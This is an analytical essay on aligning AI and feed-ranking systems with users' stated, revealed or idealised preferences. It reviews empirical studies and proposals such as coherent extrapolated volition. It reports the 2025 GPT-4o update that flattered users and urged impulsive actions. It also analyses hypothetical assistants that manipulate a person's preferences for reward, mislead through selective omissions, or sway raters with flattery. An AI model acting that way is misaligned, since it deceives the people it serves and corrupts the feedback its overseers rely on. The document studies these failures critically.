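The posts that people liked or reposted tended to fit their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 for Democrats and Republicans. For posts they replied to, the correlations were close to zero, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Yet according to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and that X then shows them more such posts.

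Suppose a man comes across a false claim about vaccines and writes a reply to correct it. His reply shows that he would rather answer the claim than leave it unanswered. It doesn't show that he wants to see more claims like it, because by then he no longer had the option of not seeing it. His options were constrained, so the system could infer the wrong preference even if he were fully informed and had perfect self-control.

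The explanation is still tentative. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, but only about 65 (6.8 percent) were replies. They also didn't change how X weighted replies, so they can't say whether doing so would bring the feed closer to users' values.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that the person most wanted. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and was less partisan and less hostile.

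However, the simulated feed was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile because people had removed attacks on their own side, while the share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. A platform that gave people what they asked for might therefore show them more of what they already believed. The feed also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

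The small pool of tweets may have exaggerated this problem. Engagement ranking had supplied about half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from political opponents to choose from. In another version, when a person wanted two tweets equally, the researchers ranked the less hostile one higher. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing people's exposure to their own side, but it added the researchers' own judgement about what people should see.

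Northwestern University (2026) reports a longer test, in which researchers compared feeds over two months and surveyed users weekly. One feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often. Its users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform about as much as before. Here too, the researchers decided which posts to demote, so the result shows that users tolerated the change, but not that they would have chosen it.

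Platforms already use stated preferences to some extent. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many platforms survey users about individual posts and that using the answers in ranking can make people more likely to keep using the service. Platforms still rank mainly by engagement, partly because they have far more clicks than survey answers and partly because they earn money from advertising.

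### Young adults choose a news feed

People may choose differently when they think about a whole feed. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 American social media users aged 19 to 24. Each first had a minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they usually would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of that content they would want in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but had not engaged with them significantly more while scrolling.

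In an interview, each participant then arranged a feed for one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Participants chose from 15 real Facebook posts and explained their choices. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by the engagement they had originally received. On average, participants' feeds resembled the engagement-ranked feed less than random orderings did, and they put more trustworthy sources near the top.

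Their feeds also mixed left- and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement feed did. One participant put Fox News and CNN side by side so that the reader wouldn't get only one kind of content. This mix seems to conflict with the results from the simulated Twitter feed, but the tasks were different. The Twitter users said what they wanted, one tweet at a time, while these participants planned a whole feed for someone else. Someone might turn down every tweet from the other side and still think that a good feed should include some. The researchers had also deliberately included sources from both sides in the 15 posts.

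Two participants readily said they wanted an educational and trustworthy feed, but they knew too little about American politics and the news outlets involved to recognise posts that fit. They ended up choosing controversial, attention-grabbing posts, much as an engagement ranking would. Two others deliberately imitated a company trying to keep people on its site.

Kim and colleagues excluded four people who had no gap between engagement and stated preference, so the study can't show how common that gap is. Twenty people are also too few to represent young Americans. Participants chose for a fictional person, so their feeds show what they thought was good for someone to read, which may not be what they would open themselves.

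### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release the update.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed the model's memory of past conversations and its training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because several things changed at once, nobody outside the company can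 tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people using the old one. The users with the new model seemed to like it. The results of OpenAI's standard automated tests also generally looked good, though none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured flattery. But some of its expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported flattery.

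OpenAI sided with the users despite these impressions and completed the release on Friday 25 April, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

General and expert judgement clearly diverged here, and by OpenAI's later standard the experts were closer to the truth. This is weaker evidence for expertise than the pharmacists' purchases, because researchers had tested the pharmacists' knowledge separately. OpenAI's testers had absorbed the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, so their unease may have come from knowing what ChatGPT was supposed to be like rather than what its users would want if they were better informed. One success also doesn't show how often such testers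 object to harmless updates.

User feedback also contributed to the reversal. The company says it spent the weekend monitoring signals that included this feedback, so the public may have partly corrected the verdict of the small test group. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy hearing that one idea is brilliant but become suspicious when the next nine get the same praise. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not published ratings from the same users before and after they noticed the flattery.

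OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to stop a release, even when user tests look good. It promised to give more weight to its experts' impressions, and planned to let some volunteers try certain models early and comment on them. It also said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily and let people choose between several default personalities.

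### Known biases in public votes

Private companies rarely publish their users' ratings, but the French government does. Its free website, compar:IA, lets anyone type a request, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. Between October 2024 and February 2026, the site collected more than 250,000 votes, mostly on conversations in French (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026).

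The paper lists several influences on votes besides the quality of the information. Voters may favour answers that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that contain more emojis, and they may favour models that respond quickly. The opening of an answer can affect them more than the rest, and some may vote without reading both answers carefully. The paper also cites earlier research on people's preference for flattery.

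The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use. Suppose two models give equally good information, but one wins 60 percent of the votes because its answers are longer. The formula scores that model ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher, and more votes would not reveal that the lead comes from length. Some voters may want longer answers, and the votes can't distinguish them from people who mistake length for quality.

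The voters are also self-selected. Many came through schools and universities, and some were probably testing the models rather than doing a real task. Since the site may publish their conversations, they tend to avoid confidential work. The site doesn't ask for age or occupation, so researchers can't correct for any of this. Termignon and colleagues describe the ranking as exploratory and educational, and say that comparing two answers can miss factual completeness, long-term usefulness and safety.

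After the vote, the site reveals the models' names and estimates how much energy each answer used. Someone who cares about energy might now prefer the answer she voted against, but the site has already recorded her vote. The site also doesn't show whether the answer she chose was correct.

### Asking again after people have acted

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* describes an attempt to collect people's later judgements of chatbot answers in everyday life. Eight people used a browser extension for two weeks. When they discussed one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, with a chatbot, the extension asked them to rate the answer. If they later opened an email that used many of the same words, it showed them the old conversation and asked them to rate it again.

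The extension recorded 182 conversations and collected second ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. If trust had not shifted, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4.5 percent of the time, according to the researchers' test (p = 0.045). Ratings of accuracy and clarity also mostly fell when they changed, but these results were not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

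Interviews suggest why some people changed their minds. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described to her. A colleague told her the policy was no longer in force, and she confirmed this elsewhere. Like the television shopper, she wanted the same thing throughout but learned that ChatGPT's answer was wrong. Another participant raised his ratings after reading several papers on the subject he had discussed.

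The study demonstrates a method, but it included too few people to estimate how often users change their minds. The researchers tested five qualities. If the tests were independent and nothing had really changed, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. The 71 pairs of ratings are also not independent, because one disappointed person could supply many of them. Homework made up 69 percent of the recorded conversations, so the data include little about decisions with serious consequences.

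It is also unclear what people had learned by the time they rated an answer again, because a matching email doesn't show that someone followed the advice or found out how it turned out. The second request may itself have made people more critical. One participant said the repeated questions made her notice how readily chatbots agreed with her. The researchers also can't rule out hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome think they should have seen it coming.

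### What logs leave out

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to sell his car to pay for a business idea. It encourages him, he clicks thumbs-up, and he never mentions the idea again. The log would be the same whether he started a successful business, lost the money or forgot about the idea, so even a company with a billion such logs couldn't tell from them how often each outcome happened.

Watching him for longer may not help. If he keeps using the chatbot happily for years, his long-term satisfaction will be high, even if he lost the money and blames the economy. To find out whether the advice was good, someone has to learn what happened to the business and what he could reasonably have expected when he asked. He then has to judge the advice knowing those facts.

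Logs are just as ambiguous when people have few options. A woman may open a social network every day because she enjoys it or because her friends post their news nowhere else, and her visits look the same either way. She could give her reason if asked, but to learn whether she would choose a different network, someone would have to ask her about one that her friends had also joined.

Companies also need to be careful about whom they ask. Surveying only current users misses those who left because of bad advice, and if a company waits for a sign that someone has acted, as the browser extension did, it misses everyone whose actions leave no trace online. A random sample of earlier conversations would avoid both problems if the company could still reach those users and they were willing to answer. Even then, some would not yet know how things had turned out.

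## Proposals to align AI with informed or idealised preferences

Clicks and ratings don't show what people would want if they knew more, so some researchers have proposed that AI should aim for these better-informed preferences. In the most ambitious proposal, an AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want after a long period of learning and reflection. Other proposals consider what people would want with only a little more information, and some don't use preferences as the aim at all.

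### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) distinguishes a person's decision from their "volition" using the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but Fred thinks it is in box A, so he asks for box A. His decision is to take box A, but his volition is for box B. A helper could tell Fred where the diamond is, hand him box B, or secretly move the diamond into box A. She could also let him make the mistake so that he is more careful next time. But she wouldn't think she had helped him just because he asked for box A and got it.

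Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what he would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should start by doing this for all of humanity and act where the results agree. In his words, it should find what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. He illustrates each condition:

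- Knowing more corrects Fred's mistake about the boxes.
- Thinking faster helps someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, she would see a simpler way and prefer it.
- Being more the person he wishes he were changes Fred's mind about murdering Steve. Fred says Steve is a danger to others, but he really just hates him, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him, so the AI leaves it out of his volition.
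- Growing up together means that the AI models people as they would develop by living and arguing with one another, not alone in a padded cell.

The third condition deals with temptation, which often remains even after a person learns more. It relies on the preferences Fred would endorse if he knew more.

#### What has to agree

Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can go badly. It has "spread" if the AI can't predict what the person would want. It has "muddle" if the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Its "distance" is how hard the result would be to explain to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the truth about the boxes immediately, but he might find the wishes of a much wiser Fred incomprehensible.

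People's volitions cohere when many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly disagree. A clear, strong preference held by 10 percent of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent, which couldn't happen in a majority vote.

Yudkowsky also thought the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought the AI shouldn't encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He treated these rules as provisional, and worried that too much compromise would make it hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design.

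When the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI should keep their options open and wait. It would presumably do this for Anna, whose choice between a quiet life and a public one depended on which she tried first. If the results are too chaotic overall, an early version of the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives a simpler example. Even after much more thought, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then protect people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. If it found no agreement even about the paperclips, its developers should suspect their method of extrapolation. But they couldn't safely keep trying new methods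 until one gave acceptable answers, because that method would probably have faults that were harder to detect.

#### The case for it

The main argument for aligning AI with idealised preferences is that people's moral views improve. Yudkowsky points out that racial segregation on American buses was within living memory, and expects later generations to be horrified by some of what we do now. Programmers who wrote their own principles into a superintelligence might make their mistakes permanent. They would also leave out most of what people care about, since nobody can list it all.

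Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle. If they had instead asked it for what they would want after learning and reflecting more, they could have left room for views they did not yet hold. If humanity learned and reflected more, it could also decide to replace this procedure, or to have no such AI at all.

The procedure might also attract wide support before anyone knows its results. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to settle the question by experiment rather than by averaging their figures. People with different values might similarly agree on how to extrapolate those values.

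#### The difficulties

No one knows how to extrapolate a person's idealised preferences, and the result would be hard to check. Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping a friend should stop where the friend would no longer readily agree, because people are bad at predicting one another and too fond of interfering. If the friend says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky allows an AI to go further because he assumes it would extrapolate much better than people do. But the further it extrapolates, the less the person can confirm that the result is accurate.

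Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different self-endorsing final procedures, or might all lead to nearly the same one. If they lead to different ones, the programmers will have had far more influence than anyone else, which he wanted to avoid.

Another problem is how to combine people's volitions. Arbital mentions a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which representatives of different views bargain. A small group that cares intensely about animals could then protect them, because most people would not care much about being allowed to hurt animals.

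Yudkowsky added a warning in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg. In Bostrom's original version, if the bargaining fails, one participant chosen at random becomes dictator. Suppose that 1 percent of people would genuinely like to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99 percent, the lottery is then worth at most

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

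They would do slightly better with a future worth nothing, so the 1 percent could demand all the resources in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky concludes that the bargaining must not start from a random dictator. Two ways of combining the same volitions can also produce very different futures, even if the AI has extrapolated each one perfectly.

For these reasons, Arbital recommends coherent extrapolated volition only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated aim. It says that a developer's first advanced AI should have a limited task instead.

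### Gabriel's six targets

Gabriel considers a wider range of aims, mostly for an AI that serves one person:

| Target | What the AI does | Gabriel's main difficulty with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person literally tells it to do | King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means | He may be misinformed, irrational or planning harm |
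| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he prefers | People choose things that harm them or others, and adapt to poor options |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | Nobody can simply observe these preferences, and they may still be harmful |
| Interests | What is objectively best for him | Stealing may be in his interest, but it wrongs someone else |
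| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society sees it | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Gabriel grants that an AI following informed preferences would avoid many errors and might come closer to what people really want. However, developers could no longer rely on observation alone, because they would have to correct the preferences they observe. They would also still have to deal with harmful preferences, since a man who wants to ruin a business rival may know exactly what this would involve and reason perfectly about how to do it.

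Some philosophers reply that a fully rational person must also have worthwhile ends. On this view, someone who spent their life counting blades of grass and neglected their health and friendships would be irrational. Gabriel thinks this idea of rationality is too disputed to guide an AI.

Gabriel prefers to align AI with moral principles, which can combine several of the targets. For example, an AI might follow a person's directions unless this would harm someone else. He thinks developers need fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, but don't need to find the true moral theory. Endorsement on reflection is also a kind of idealisation, but it applies to people's judgements about principles instead of to everything they want.

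In *The alignment problem's problem*, Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) argue that Gabriel dismisses idealised preferences too quickly. They offer a theory of idealised observers and an empirical method for approximating what such observers would prefer, and argue that these answer his objections.

Researchers can't observe a perfectly informed person, as Gabriel worries, but an empirical method would help them estimate some of what that person would choose. Economists did this by comparing pharmacists with other shoppers. Researchers would still have to decide which people and which facts to use.

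Appealing to an idealised observer rules out harmful preferences only if the observer is defined in the right way. A man could know all the relevant facts and still want to ruin his rival. Philosophers often imagine an ideal observer as impartial as well as informed, and an impartial observer wouldn't want to ruin the rival. But impartiality is a moral standard, so defenders of this approach have to argue for it separately.

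A defender could also accept Gabriel's point and keep informed preferences as one part of the aim. An AI can learn that the man wants to ruin his rival and still refuse to help him. Gabriel concludes from Hume's argument that an AI may need further limits on what it does. An AI aligned with most of the other targets may need them too.

### What people would do with a little more information

Conditional revealed preference is a more modest idea. Under it, a claim about someone's values should explain what she does now and predict what she would do in quite different situations, for example if she had different information or expected other people to behave differently.

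For example, if the woman opens a social network every day only because her friends use it, she should leave when they move to another one. Someone can check this prediction if her friends ever move.

Coherent extrapolated volition also depends on what people would do in a different situation, but that situation is so remote that nobody can calculate or observe what they would do. The proposal is also a poor guide to how people behave when they learn one more fact, because they are still busy, forgetful and prone to mistakes. A perfect reasoner told that two headache pills had similar ingredients might switch to the cheaper one, but the consumers given this information in the 1983 experiment did not noticeably change their choices.

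An observer making these predictions needs a good model of people, including their beliefs and typical errors. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, so the observer also needs assumptions about which explanations of someone's behaviour are reasonable.

Accurate predictions also don't settle which prediction an AI should act on. An AI could correctly predict how a patient would respond to each of the surgeon's two descriptions of an operation and still not know whether to recommend the operation. The method works best when a person has a clear purpose and lacks one or two facts, as the television shopper did.

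### Aims other than preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. If so, an AI can use a preference as evidence of what someone values without making preference satisfaction its goal. They propose that each AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

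Suppose a student asks an AI tutor at midnight to write her essay. The tutor would have to predict whether she would still want this after perfect reflection in order to act on her idealised preferences. If it instead aims to be a good tutor, it needs to know what tutors are for, and it might help her plan an essay she can finish by morning. The standard of a good tutor is much easier to specify, and people already have practice judging whether human tutors meet it.

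A general-purpose assistant has a vaguer role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align it with the ideal of a good assistant, but people will disagree about what that is. The people negotiating rules for an AI may also be poorly informed. Parents who don't know how students use an AI tutor could agree to a rule they would reject if they knew, so the case for informed preferences applies to the negotiators too.

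#### Thick models of value

A person's ranking of options shows what they prefer but not why. Two people may put their careers before their families, one out of ambition and the other because of social pressure. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems and institutions therefore need "thick models of value", which also represent people's reasons and how their values fit together.

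Edelman and colleagues accept that economists can correct a ranking by removing choices people made while uninformed or addicted. But economists need a standard from outside the ranking to decide what counts as full information or addiction. Edelman and colleagues think it would be better to state this standard openly.

Writing values down in ordinary language doesn't solve the problem either. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI told to be helpful might supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, and the word "helpful" doesn't determine which is right.

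A thick model limits what can count as a value, much as grammar limits what can count as a sentence. Edelman and colleagues describe a method by Klingefjord and others in which a language model interviews people about difficult cases. In one case, they are asked how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants might begin with slogans such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice", but the method records what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, such as whether it was kind or supportive. It counts these criteria as values only if people don't treat them merely as means to something else.

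The format can also help with conflicts between values. Someone torn between honesty and tact may find that she cares about respect for the listener, which explains when each should come first.

This approach may find agreement that slogans hide, but some of that agreement could be shallow. Two people can both want the girl to receive compassion and still disagree about whether compassion means telling her that abortion is wrong. The format also excludes the pursuit of wealth on the grounds that wealth is only a means, though some people seem to want it for itself. Edelman and colleagues aim to leave people free to decide which values to hold, but their definition already rules some out. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

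#### A floor that wishes cannot override

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want to limit the authority of every kind of preference. They propose four requirements that an AI must meet whatever people want. The AI should be as competent as possible at solving the user's problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. For instance, it may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. If it can't meet all the requirements, it should refuse. Within these limits, it can adapt to people's cultures and to reasonable differences in their values.

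Developers can check each requirement without finding out what people prefer. They can compare an AI's claims with the facts, its advice with the results, and its stated confidence with its internal probabilities. Lawfulness here mostly means not helping people bribe officials, fabricate evidence or otherwise escape rules that apply to everyone.

Kazeev and Phan also argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate information, competence, honesty and predictable rules. They compare these to John Rawls's primary goods, things people have reason to want whatever else they want. Coherent extrapolated volition already relies on accuracy and competence, because it has to work out what people would want if they knew more.

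The proposals can conflict over honesty. A woman training for a marathon may train harder if an AI exaggerates her chances. An AI following extrapolated volition would lie to her if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of such lies. Kazeev and Phan would allow an AI to emphasise encouraging facts, as an honest doctor might, but not to say anything false. They worry that an AI judged only by results would learn to deceive people for their own good.

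Kazeev and Phan argue that honesty is useful for almost any goal, which supports a general rule of honesty but not a rule without exceptions. In the marathon case, the lie serves the runner's goal better than the truth. Kazeev and Phan could reply that an AI can't reliably tell which lies are harmless, or that nobody could trust its encouragement if it sometimes lied. These are good reasons, but a well-informed runner might want an honest AI for the same reasons. Kazeev and Phan also describe the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. They therefore justify it partly by an idealised preference, though they don't let idealised preferences change it afterwards.

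They support the floor with evidence that many people hold values that would violate it. Some of this evidence is weak. In one survey, about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common, but this shows only what they think happens, not whether they approve of it. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work was never justifiable, which is stronger evidence.

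Kazeev and Phan describe these attitudes as rational adaptations to bad institutions. Conditional revealed preference could help because it is based on what the same people would do if they expected others to follow the rules. If they would then stop using connections, an AI could learn that they value a fair system without learning to help them with nepotism.

Lawfulness can also conflict with honesty. The European "right to be forgotten" can require an AI to leave out true information about someone. Kazeev and Phan propose that the AI omit as little as the law allows and disclose the omission where it can. But if a government requires an AI to state a falsehood, no answer is both lawful and honest, and the developer has to obey or leave the market.

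### When the AI changes what people want

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show that it may be unclear whose wishes an AI should follow, even when it serves only one person. In their example, a woman called Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

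They then suppose that developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly content, though the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified.

Waiting for a hindsight rating would not solve this. The television shopper's later rating was useful because he discovered for himself that the set lacked 8K, but Alice would give hers after the assistant had already changed what she wants.

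#### Which Bob should judge?

Carroll and colleagues use θ for a person's state of mind, including beliefs, preferences and emotions, and R_θ for the value a person in that state gives to an event. Standard methods assume a single, fixed R. If θ can change, someone has to decide which R_θ to use to evaluate each event.

In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he would hate this, and the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, who scores each further showing at +100. If Bob judges each showing by his state of mind at the time, the total after n showings is

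−100 + 100(n − 1).

This is 0 after two showings and 100 after three. If doing nothing scores 0, the AI does better by converting Bob whenever it has at least three steps. If only the final Bob judges, the AI does best by converting him immediately. If only the original Bob judges, the AI leaves him alone. But if he had started as a believer, the same rule would make the AI keep him one, even if he later began to change his mind.

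Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which version of a person's preferences to use when judging an AI's behaviour. Each one either rewards some undesirable influence on the person or is so cautious that it often requires the AI to do nothing. They suggest that ordinary RLHF resembles using the person's preferences after the AI has influenced them, because raters judge an answer after reading it. The AI can therefore gain by swaying raters with flattery or an air of authority.

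They class coherent extrapolated volition as a "privileged reward", which evaluates everything by the preferences of one state of mind. Someone has to choose that state, and an AI that serves it may still lead the person away from it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI serving that ambition would encourage him to become one and, when he then hated the life, would have no reason to let him stop.

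Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule of their own. An AI may follow a plan only if, in every state of mind the person could reach, he would consider the plan at least as good as the AI doing nothing:

EU_θ(plan) ≥ EU_θ(nothing), for every reachable θ.

Here EU_θ is the total value he would expect from the plan in state θ. The AI then looks for the best plan that satisfies the rule. This rules out converting Bob, but it can also rule out useful influence. For example, the rule would forbid music lessons if the pupil might end up wishing he had never taken them.

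#### Informing and persuading

The mathematics represents informing Bob and manipulating him in the same way, as a change in θ. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same structure. Suppose the AI instead plays Bob classical music, which he dislikes at first and then loves. Many people would think he had gained something, even though the scores could be the same in both stories.

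An AI that misleads people is a serious problem for any proposal that relies on informed preferences, because the AI may be the one supplying the information. If it tells Alice that her diet is harmless when it isn't, her new preference is clearly not informed. But it could also mislead her with true statements by mentioning only the reassuring studies. Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty would count this as dishonest, because it rules out strategic omissions made to win approval.

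An AI could give someone all the relevant facts and still influence their decision through the order and emphasis it chose. Velleman argued that a person may keep a desire after one presentation of the facts but lose it after another. Developers could test for this by giving similar people the same facts from different sources and in different orders. If people reached the same decision each time, the facts would probably explain it. If their decisions differed, calling any one of them "informed" would hide the influence of whoever arranged the facts.

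### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that an AI can't avoid changing people's preferences. They propose that developers measure and control its influence on how those preferences develop.

They base this on three claims drawn from research in psychology and economics. The first is that people have several layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of their identity, and abstract values. For example, Alice can want a burger, plan to lose weight and think of herself as someone who keeps promises.

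The second claim is that preferences in every layer change, both with factors such as age and hunger and because of what people choose. After choosing between two options, people often come to like the chosen option more and the other less, especially if their original preference was weak. A recommender that makes the first choice for someone could therefore help create the taste it later detects.

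The third claim is that people form preferences through interaction, including when someone asks about them. They may express different preferences depending on whether they choose between two options or put a price on each. An assistant may therefore influence Alice's answer just by asking what she ideally wants to eat.

Kanwal and Tran want preferences to develop in a way that is coherent, endorsed on reflection and grounded in good evidence. They also want limits on manipulation and want people to remain able to act for themselves when the future is uncertain. By these standards, the assistant that soothed Alice did badly. Her final preferences may be coherent, and she endorses them, but they rest on false comfort about her health.

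This improves on looking only at her final satisfaction, but someone must still judge what counts as good evidence or manipulation. Kanwal and Tran note that schools and public health campaigns already shape people's preferences deliberately, and that many people consider this legitimate. However, citizens can usually see such a campaign and argue about it in public, while an assistant can influence each user differently and in private.

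The standards can also conflict. Suppose Alice learns the real risks of her diet and decides that she prefers a slightly shorter life with burgers. If the assistant keeps steering her towards salads, it protects her earlier commitment but overrides an informed decision. If it helps her order the burgers, it respects that decision but may also have influenced it. To find out whether it did, someone would have to check what the assistant told her about the risks and what it left out.
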